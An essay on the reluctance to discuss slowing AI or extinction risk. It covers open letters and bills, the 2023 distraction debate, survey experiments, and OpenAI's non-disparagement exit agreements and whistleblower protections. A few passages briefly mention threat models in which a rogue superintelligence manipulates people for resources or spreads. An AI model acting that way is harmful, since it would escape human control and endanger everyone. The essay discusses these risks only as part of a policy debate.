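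Some people avoided proposing a slowdown because of the AI race. Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race could itself do harm, even before anyone was seriously racing, by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and by raising the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

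Grace's game shows how this could happen. At a 50% chance of destruction, two players who each expect the other to hold back will both hold back and lose nothing. If officials and executives on both sides keep saying that the other side is racing, both will build and each can expect to lose six units, even though neither has changed its goals or learned anything new about the technology.

The danger is plausible, but a taboo on race talk would be a poor remedy. If a rival is racing, people need to be able to say so. Anyone arguing for a slowdown also has to address the race, because it is the main objection. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed framing AI development differently, which leaves people free to dispute whether the race exists.

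### How a silence of this kind breaks

lc's post was popular, which is odd for a forbidden subject. LessWrong's index page *Slowing Down AI* lists it at 687 points in readers' votes and Grace's essay at 558. One commenter under lc's post wondered whether there had ever been a real consensus against the idea of slowing AI down, or whether people had only been signalling one to each other.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a group can stay silent about something that many of its members would willingly discuss. In the model he set out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to speaking up.

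If 100 people each wait for a different number of others to speak first, from 0 to 99, all of them will eventually speak. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on. But if the threshold of 1 were raised to 2, the other 99 would stay quiet after the first person spoke, because each would need to hear from at least two people.

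The two groups' average thresholds differ by only a hundredth of a point, and a survey of their private opinions might find no difference at all. Yet an observer who saw only the second group would conclude that 99 people disagreed with one eccentric. If an outsider then speaks up, two people have spoken, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in and everyone else follows. This supports Grace's point about people outside the safety community. It also suggests why Price's plan might work, since a respected speaker probably counts as more than one person.

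Professionals may have avoided discussing slowing AI in a similar way. Grace reported that in surveys the typical machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, so many were already privately worried. She also quoted Yudkowsky's concern that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top laboratories. A few months later he published an essay titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

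While thresholds were changing, many people also revised their views of what AI could do after OpenAI released ChatGPT, three weeks before Grace's essay. One commenter on lc's post had argued for years against antagonizing the industry, but changed his position mainly because he now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040. Granovetter's model explains why a silence can end suddenly, but it can't be used to identify which event ended this one.

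### Calls to slow AI since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused as requested, but newspapers and parliaments were now discussing whether to slow AI down. Two months later, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

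The proposals then became more drastic. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Opponents replied that nobody can say precisely where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins, and that a ban could hold back useful automation and push research underground.

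People inside the industry had joined in by then. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These were the friendly developers whom safety advocates had been afraid to alienate. Their agreement in 2026 undercuts the assumption that they were bound to treat the idea of slowing down as an attack, though it doesn't prove that they would have welcomed it ten years earlier, when the systems were much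 weaker.

President Trump was not persuaded, and late that September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). His refusal may do more to prevent a slowdown than the old reticence ever did, and advocates of a slowdown have reason to complain about it, but it is not a taboo. A proposal is taboo when people expect to be punished for raising it, so they never hear it argued well and never improve it. Executives, scientists and legislators were proposing a slowdown in public, and they could keep doing so after Trump turned it down.

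Open debate has also changed what people disagree about. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it fairly clear that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would restrain AI development a good deal. It argues that the hard questions are which restraints are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. It is somewhat more hopeful about domestic regulation, but still pessimistic overall. In that debate, people still raise the old worries about racing and coordination, but as objections to particular plans, and supporters can try to design plans that meet them.

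## Nature's 2023 call to stop talking about AI doomsday

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most decorated scientists, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they hoped to "open up discussion", and that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks.

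In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial called for less talk of AI doomsday. The first of its two reasons was that if governments come to see AI as an all-powerful machine, they will compete to develop it so that they can benefit from it and control it. That competition, the editorial argued, helps technology companies by bringing in investment and weakening the case for regulating them. It added that an arms race over military AI was already raising the risk of a catastrophic war.

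Their second argument was that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and leaves other people out. They quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who said letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted the British government's upcoming AI summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

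Neither reason depends on extinction being unlikely. Someone who thought it quite likely could still fear that talking about it would start a race, or resent how few people were doing the talking. But the editors treated the likelihood as settled by contrasting existential risks with "actual" ones. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editors had dismissed the concern "without engagement". The second reason also supports a different remedy from the one in the headline, since more people can join a discussion without anyone dropping the subject.

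### The case for distraction

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued the point in more detail in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that AI was already doing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They argued that companies were drawing regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary ones. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to reduce "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless, and a promise to guard against a distant catastrophe does require little of a company today.

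Hanna and Bender also objected that people who warn of extinction cite company reports of remarkable AI abilities, which outsiders often cannot check. OpenAI, for example, claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody outside the company could test this because OpenAI would not describe the data. Hanna and Bender wanted policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research into observable harms. That standard is sensible for choosing between harms that people have already suffered, but it excludes any danger that has yet to occur. The pair also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That was a judgement about the systems of 2023, so their confidence that rogue AI is a fantasy needs rechecking as the systems change.

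Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was more concerned with who controls the technology. When Hinton resigned from Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity, she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that he was missing the point, because the greatest risk came from the corporations that control AI. A few weeks later, Malay Mail (2023) reported her view that the industry was gaining too much influence over its own regulation. She expected meaningful rules to come only from "building power and making demands by the people who are most at risk", and put her hopes in privacy law and labour organising. Meyer (2023) heard her speak in Berlin that week and, in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, classed both her position and the extinction warning as extremes.

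Whittaker's argument is a good reason to distrust executives who offer to help write the rules, but a weaker reason to avoid discussing extinction. Anyone who believes that a few companies are building something that could kill everyone has even more reason to want those companies under public control.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explained how talk of extinction could distract from other problems. All four were AI researchers, and one was a vice president at Google. They noted that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to concentrate on a few subjects. A danger as dramatic as extinction could draw much of that attention at once.

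Richards and colleagues also claimed that work against present harms helps to prevent later disasters. People who learn to resist manipulation by today's scammers and chatbots, for instance, would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. But they argued that work aimed at superintelligence might do nothing about present harms, or might make them worse. A ban on releasing AI models openly might help to stop a rogue AI from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

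They thought extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed everyone would destroy its own means of survival. In their view, that would change only if machines could run the whole economy without people, from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene before then. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubted that chances to intervene would be worth much once a superintelligence existed, because it could probably find resources without human help or manipulate people into providing them.

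The essay's conclusion was much milder than *Nature*'s headline. Richards and colleagues argued that extinction from AI should not rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but they wanted research on it to continue. They also acknowledged that the warnings had made policymakers and the public notice AI safety. A reader could accept this and still want people to discuss extinction freely. The essay's reassurance depends on such discussion, because people will only stop in response to warning signs if they know what those signs mean.

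### How unlikely a danger must be before people can ignore it

Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's centre for existential risk, replied to *Nature* twice. In July 2023, Price and Connelly pointed out that people can worry about two things at once and that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, a society will struggle to handle any other threat. Only people who follow the latest advances will see some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, agreed that people should talk about both and argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

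Price (2024) developed a second objection at greater length in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrowed two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is a far worse mistake. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In each case the worse error determines who has to prove what, and Price thought those who want to set aside the risk of extinction should carry the heavier burden of proof.

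Price stated his principle only in words, but it can take the form of a threshold. Suppose that discussing a danger costs *c*, including any harm people suffer because others neglected their problems in the meantime. Wrongly ignoring the danger costs *L*, and the probability of the danger is *p*. Silence then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. If discussion would avert the disaster, it is worth having whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, which is the same as saying:

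*p* > *c* / *L*

If talk of extinction were so distracting that 1,000 people died of AI's present harms who would otherwise have lived, that would be one death for every eight million in an extinction, which would kill about eight billion people. To justify silence on these grounds, the critics would have to be confident that the probability of extinction is below one in eight million. In the surveys Katja Grace reported, the typical machine learning researcher put it at 5% or more, which is at least 400,000 times that threshold.

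This calculation favors discussion because it assumes that talking about a danger removes it, which seldom happens. If discussion removes only a fraction *r* of the danger, the threshold rises to *c* / (*r* × *L*). If *r* is one in a thousand, the threshold in the example becomes one in 8,000, still far below 5%.

But *r* could be negative. If *Nature*'s editors were right that doomsday talk pushes countries into a race, discussion would add to the danger, and a larger *L* would strengthen the case for silence. So neither Price's principle nor any estimate of *p* answers the editors' first reason. The editors needed evidence that the talk was making countries race, but in the passage they only assert it.

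The threshold also depends on the response. A probability high enough to justify a conversation may be too low to justify a large research programme or a ban on new models, which have much greater downsides. Price and Richards and colleagues disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, because Price was mostly defending serious consideration of the risk, while Richards and colleagues were mostly disputing its rank among the world's priorities.

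Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in its booster rockets. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to go ahead. The managers at first agreed, but they overruled the engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, surveyed engineers who put the risk at about one in 100.

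The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Price acknowledged. Boisjoly's team worked on the part they warned about, whereas AI experts are warning about systems nobody has built yet. Other experts also disagree with them. NASA had a procedure for weighing the warning, even though it failed. Price thought no institution had that job for AI, so the responsibility fell on influential bodies such as *Nature*, whose editors could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out. He said he was not taking a side on whether the danger was real.

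Price based his acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumed three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offered this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Taken literally, his principle would require a much lower limit. A crash might kill 200 people, and extinction would kill 40 million times as many. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion, it is about one in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology is that safe.

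This is close to an objection that Price discussed, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. By the same logic, anyone could force a subject onto the agenda by describing a big enough catastrophe. Richards and colleagues made a similar complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If *L* is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. They added that people who truly reasoned this way about AI would want to stop all AI research immediately, which most AI researchers do not want.

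Price called the mugging objection reasonable, but replied that people should consider how much expertise those raising the alarm have, and that the probabilities experts claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He also considered the objection that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities to work with, while nobody has them for AI. He replied that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. He added that because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks routinely rely on rough, disputed estimates from experts.

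These answers rebut the demand to stop talking. The experts' 5% is a guess, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the risk is still far greater than one in eight million. The answers are less useful for deciding how much spending or regulation the danger justifies, because an error of that size would matter a great deal to those decisions.

### Experiments on whether existential warnings distract the public

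Both sides had mostly argued about distraction without measuring it. In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part in more than one study. They preregistered their hypotheses, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

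Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality and slant of the writing the same across groups.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it, a measure they called capability. They later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third study they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines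 changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
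| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If all 69 were false, we would still expect about three to pass an unadjusted test by chance.

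The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas distraction would have lowered them. Only one of these rises, in Study 1, clearly passed the adjusted test. Reading about extinction may make people warier of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, when people rated how much immediate harms would matter if they happened. The adjusted p-value misses the usual cut-off by only 0.001, which is no reason to dismiss the result. The fall may be a contrast effect, since biased hiring software could seem a smaller problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. In Study 3, however, the same rating rose by 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction (implied by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45). Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall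 as large as 0.42.

Study 3 was larger than Study 2, but it had no British participants, and people rated every statement instead of one from each category. The fall was therefore probably either a fluke or an effect that depends on who answers and how the question is asked. Even if it was real, it was less than 5% of the rating scale's range.

Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, so many of them can't have been judging impact by the number of deaths, which is how Price measures the loss.

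The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also express strong concern about every risk, whereas a legislature with one free week or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. Richards and colleagues based their argument on that kind of scarcity. Researchers have to study institutions to learn whether existential warnings affect funding, legislation or the attention of experts.

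### What happened to laws and money

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

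Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did rise almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues thought it was simpler to explain both the investment and the alarm by the release of ChatGPT than to explain the investment by the alarm. AI executives did have a lot of influence over policy, but so had tobacco and energy executives, who had usually played down the dangers of their products. AI companies also still had to answer for present problems, despite the claim that they were steering the debate towards the future. In early 2024, Google's chief executive apologised for an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures.

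The record on legislation also counts against a strong form of the distraction hypothesis. Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that the British summit in November 2023 had emphasized existential risk, but compared this to a climate summit focusing on global warming instead of local air pollution.

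Organisations that work on present harms continued to receive money. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations often take months to decide on grants, so some of the money awarded that summer may reflect priorities set before the statement appeared.

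On the other side, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and argued that such ideas were already shaping policy in ways that hindered efforts against present harms. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed.

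These examples show that people worried about extinction gained influence, but they don't show that people working on present harms lost any. The Californian bill also fits poorly with *Nature*'s claim that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulating companies. It would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on them, and Newsom said he was vetoing it partly because it could burden the industry. Bareis and colleagues' least convincing claim is that the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, since he has publicly attacked warnings about it.

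There were probably some trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues accept that someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little. Laws and grants addressing present harms kept coming, but interest in every aspect of AI surged after ChatGPT, so work on those harms could have grown and still received less than it would have without the extinction warnings. Researchers could look for such a loss by comparing funders or parliaments that took up the warnings with similar ones that did not. So far, critics have mostly asserted the loss. For example, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists misallocated resources among the "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk without measuring how much money or attention moved.

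### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who worry about extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less, though not because it is a distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings about AI would be most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations and want stronger regulation of AI, including of its catastrophic risks.

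In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes.

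Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They also noted that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the publicity for the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports linking chatbots to suicides. The survey measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether anyone then signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording could also have affected the results, and one unpopular message lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

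If the finding holds, it weakens the distraction hypothesis, at least for the public, because a warning that few people find compelling is unlikely to crowd out warnings that they do find compelling. Legislators and funders may respond differently, and they were the main audience for the 2023 statement. The finding also gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs in public while worrying mainly about extinction in private. That might win more support for regulation, but people would hear less of the argument that campaigners consider most important, and would have less opportunity to challenge it if it is wrong.

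## Employment contracts that limited what AI staff could say

Former OpenAI employees had much less choice about staying quiet than campaigners who say little about extinction in public, though they often knew far more than any campaigner about the company's systems. For years OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars. Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, and within a week OpenAI had abandoned most of it.

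### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. They earn it in stages, and once a portion has "vested" they normally think of it as theirs, like salary already in the bank. But departing employees who refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

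Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post. Companies can already sue people who spread damaging falsehoods about them, so the promise mainly added a ban on true statements and honest opinions. It lasted for life, and anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. In return, OpenAI let signers keep their vested equity, which they thought they already owned.

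Signers also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Outsiders therefore could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and raised the concern that some of them might now be assessing AI systems or advising governments. One commenter thought this mattered less than it seemed, because people in those jobs usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway.

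Documents that former employees gave to Vox show how OpenAI got people to sign. One letter gave them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted and reminded one of them that refusing to sign could affect their equity. One man hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, and OpenAI then told him he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI is a private company, staff can usually sell their shares only at sales it organises, so he would have been left with shares he could not sell.

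Most people signed the agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo did not. He was a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked by not signing at nearly $2 million.

### What OpenAI withdrew

The day after Piper's story, Sam Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that colleagues had noticed it about a month earlier.

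Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell their equity. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. The signatures don't prove that either man knew about the clauses, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read. But when Vox asked how the clauses got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

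Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is a poor defence because a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as CNBC reported. In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI did not promise never to exclude critics from share sales, although a spokesperson said it expected former employees to keep selling at the same price as everyone else.

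The secrecy clause could stop former employees from saying they had been released. One received an email lifting only the bans on disparaging OpenAI and recruiting its staff. This person wanted to announce the news but was still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed, so kept quiet until the company gave permission. The LessWrong post suggested a workaround borrowed from internet companies that publish a statement that they have received no secret government demands for data, then delete it if they receive one. Former employees who were free to speak would say so, making the silence of the others more noticeable. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

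Like OpenAI, Anthropic used such clauses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included them. He said that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

It is hard to know how much criticism the clauses prevented. One former OpenAI employee, who had moved to the AI testing organisation METR, commented on the LessWrong post that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced any of their decisions. They had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and thought that other pressures silenced researchers more. Confidentiality agreements stopped researchers from using anything they had seen inside a company. Companies could also collaborate less with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers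 also wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. But the commenter had sold all their OpenAI shares the year before, and someone who still had savings in the company had more to fear.

### The call for a right to warn

Less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) asked all the leading AI companies to let staff speak about risks. By TIME's count, thirteen people signed the letter, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

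They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have strong financial reasons to keep this to themselves and few duties to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, their staff are among the few people who can hold them accountable. Whistleblower laws give staff little help because most of them protect people who report illegal acts. A researcher who thinks that an AI company is about to train a system it cannot control may have no illegal act to report, unlike an engineer who discovers that a car company is faking its emissions tests.

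The signatories asked companies to make four commitments. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would give staff a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

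The last commitment is the most demanding for a company, because an employee who misjudges a risk could publish secrets, and that can't be undone. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. This leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company and a worried employee could easily disagree about that.

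### Google's review of sensitive research, and Hinton's departure

An employer can also control what its researchers publish. In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). These sensitive subjects included software that analyses faces or sorts people by race, gender or politics, as well as China, the oil industry, COVID-19 and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges.

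Google declined to comment on the story. Dave and Dastin, who wrote it, quoted an internal page about how even "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems. Some of those are good reasons for a second look. Software that guesses people's politics from their faces could do real damage, and a company may reasonably decide what research it pays for. But readers treat a published paper as a full account of what the researchers found. They can't tell if a manager has softened its criticisms, though they can at least notice when a former employee says nothing.

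Three weeks before the story appeared, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Hinton left Google in 2023 under no known order or threat. Swoboda and colleagues say he left mainly to criticise the company freely, while the magazine Prospect says he wanted to be freer to talk about AI's dangers. Hinton's own account supports Prospect's, since he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He seems to have been holding back out of consideration for his employer. At 75, and as one of the most celebrated scientists in his field, he could leave without much personal hardship. A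 junior researcher with a mortgage is more like the people Mill thought stigma could silence.

### Which secrets a company needs to keep

Companies have good reasons for keeping some things confidential. Competitors could copy a training method, thieves could use details of how a company stores its models, and employees may not speak frankly in meetings if they expect the press to publish what they say. These reasons justify keeping particular facts secret, but they are much weaker reasons for a general ban on criticism.

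When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This criticism told competitors nothing about how to build a better model. The companies' conduct also suggests they did not need the broader restrictions to protect trade secrets. Google was already checking papers for trade secrets when it added the sensitive-topics review, and OpenAI dropped its ban on disparagement but kept its confidentiality rules. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter made a similar distinction, supporting contracts that stop the spread of technical insights but opposing contracts that forbid criticism.

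Security is a harder case because a public warning that a company protects its models badly could attract thieves even if it contains no technical detail. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. An employee can often avoid it by telling a regulator instead, provided the regulator has the expertise and power to act. The need for frankness in meetings is a reason to keep colleagues' remarks private, but not to prevent a former employee from giving their own opinion of the company.

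Criticism and confidential detail are often hard to separate. A critic who says that a company rushed its safety tests will want to show how short they were, but the schedule is probably confidential. Confidentiality agreements already prevented people from using such facts, so the non-disparagement clauses mattered mainly for criticism based on public information, as the METR employee pointed out. These clauses were the hardest restriction to justify because they protected no secrets, but dropping them did not allow the best-informed criticism. The open letter's signatories therefore also wanted an exception to confidentiality.

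### Whistleblower law in 2026

California partly adopted that exception in SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. The law covers companies that train AI models with extremely large amounts of computing power. According to its text on FindLaw, these companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The danger does not have to involve anything illegal, so the law addresses the main complaint in *A Right to Warn*.

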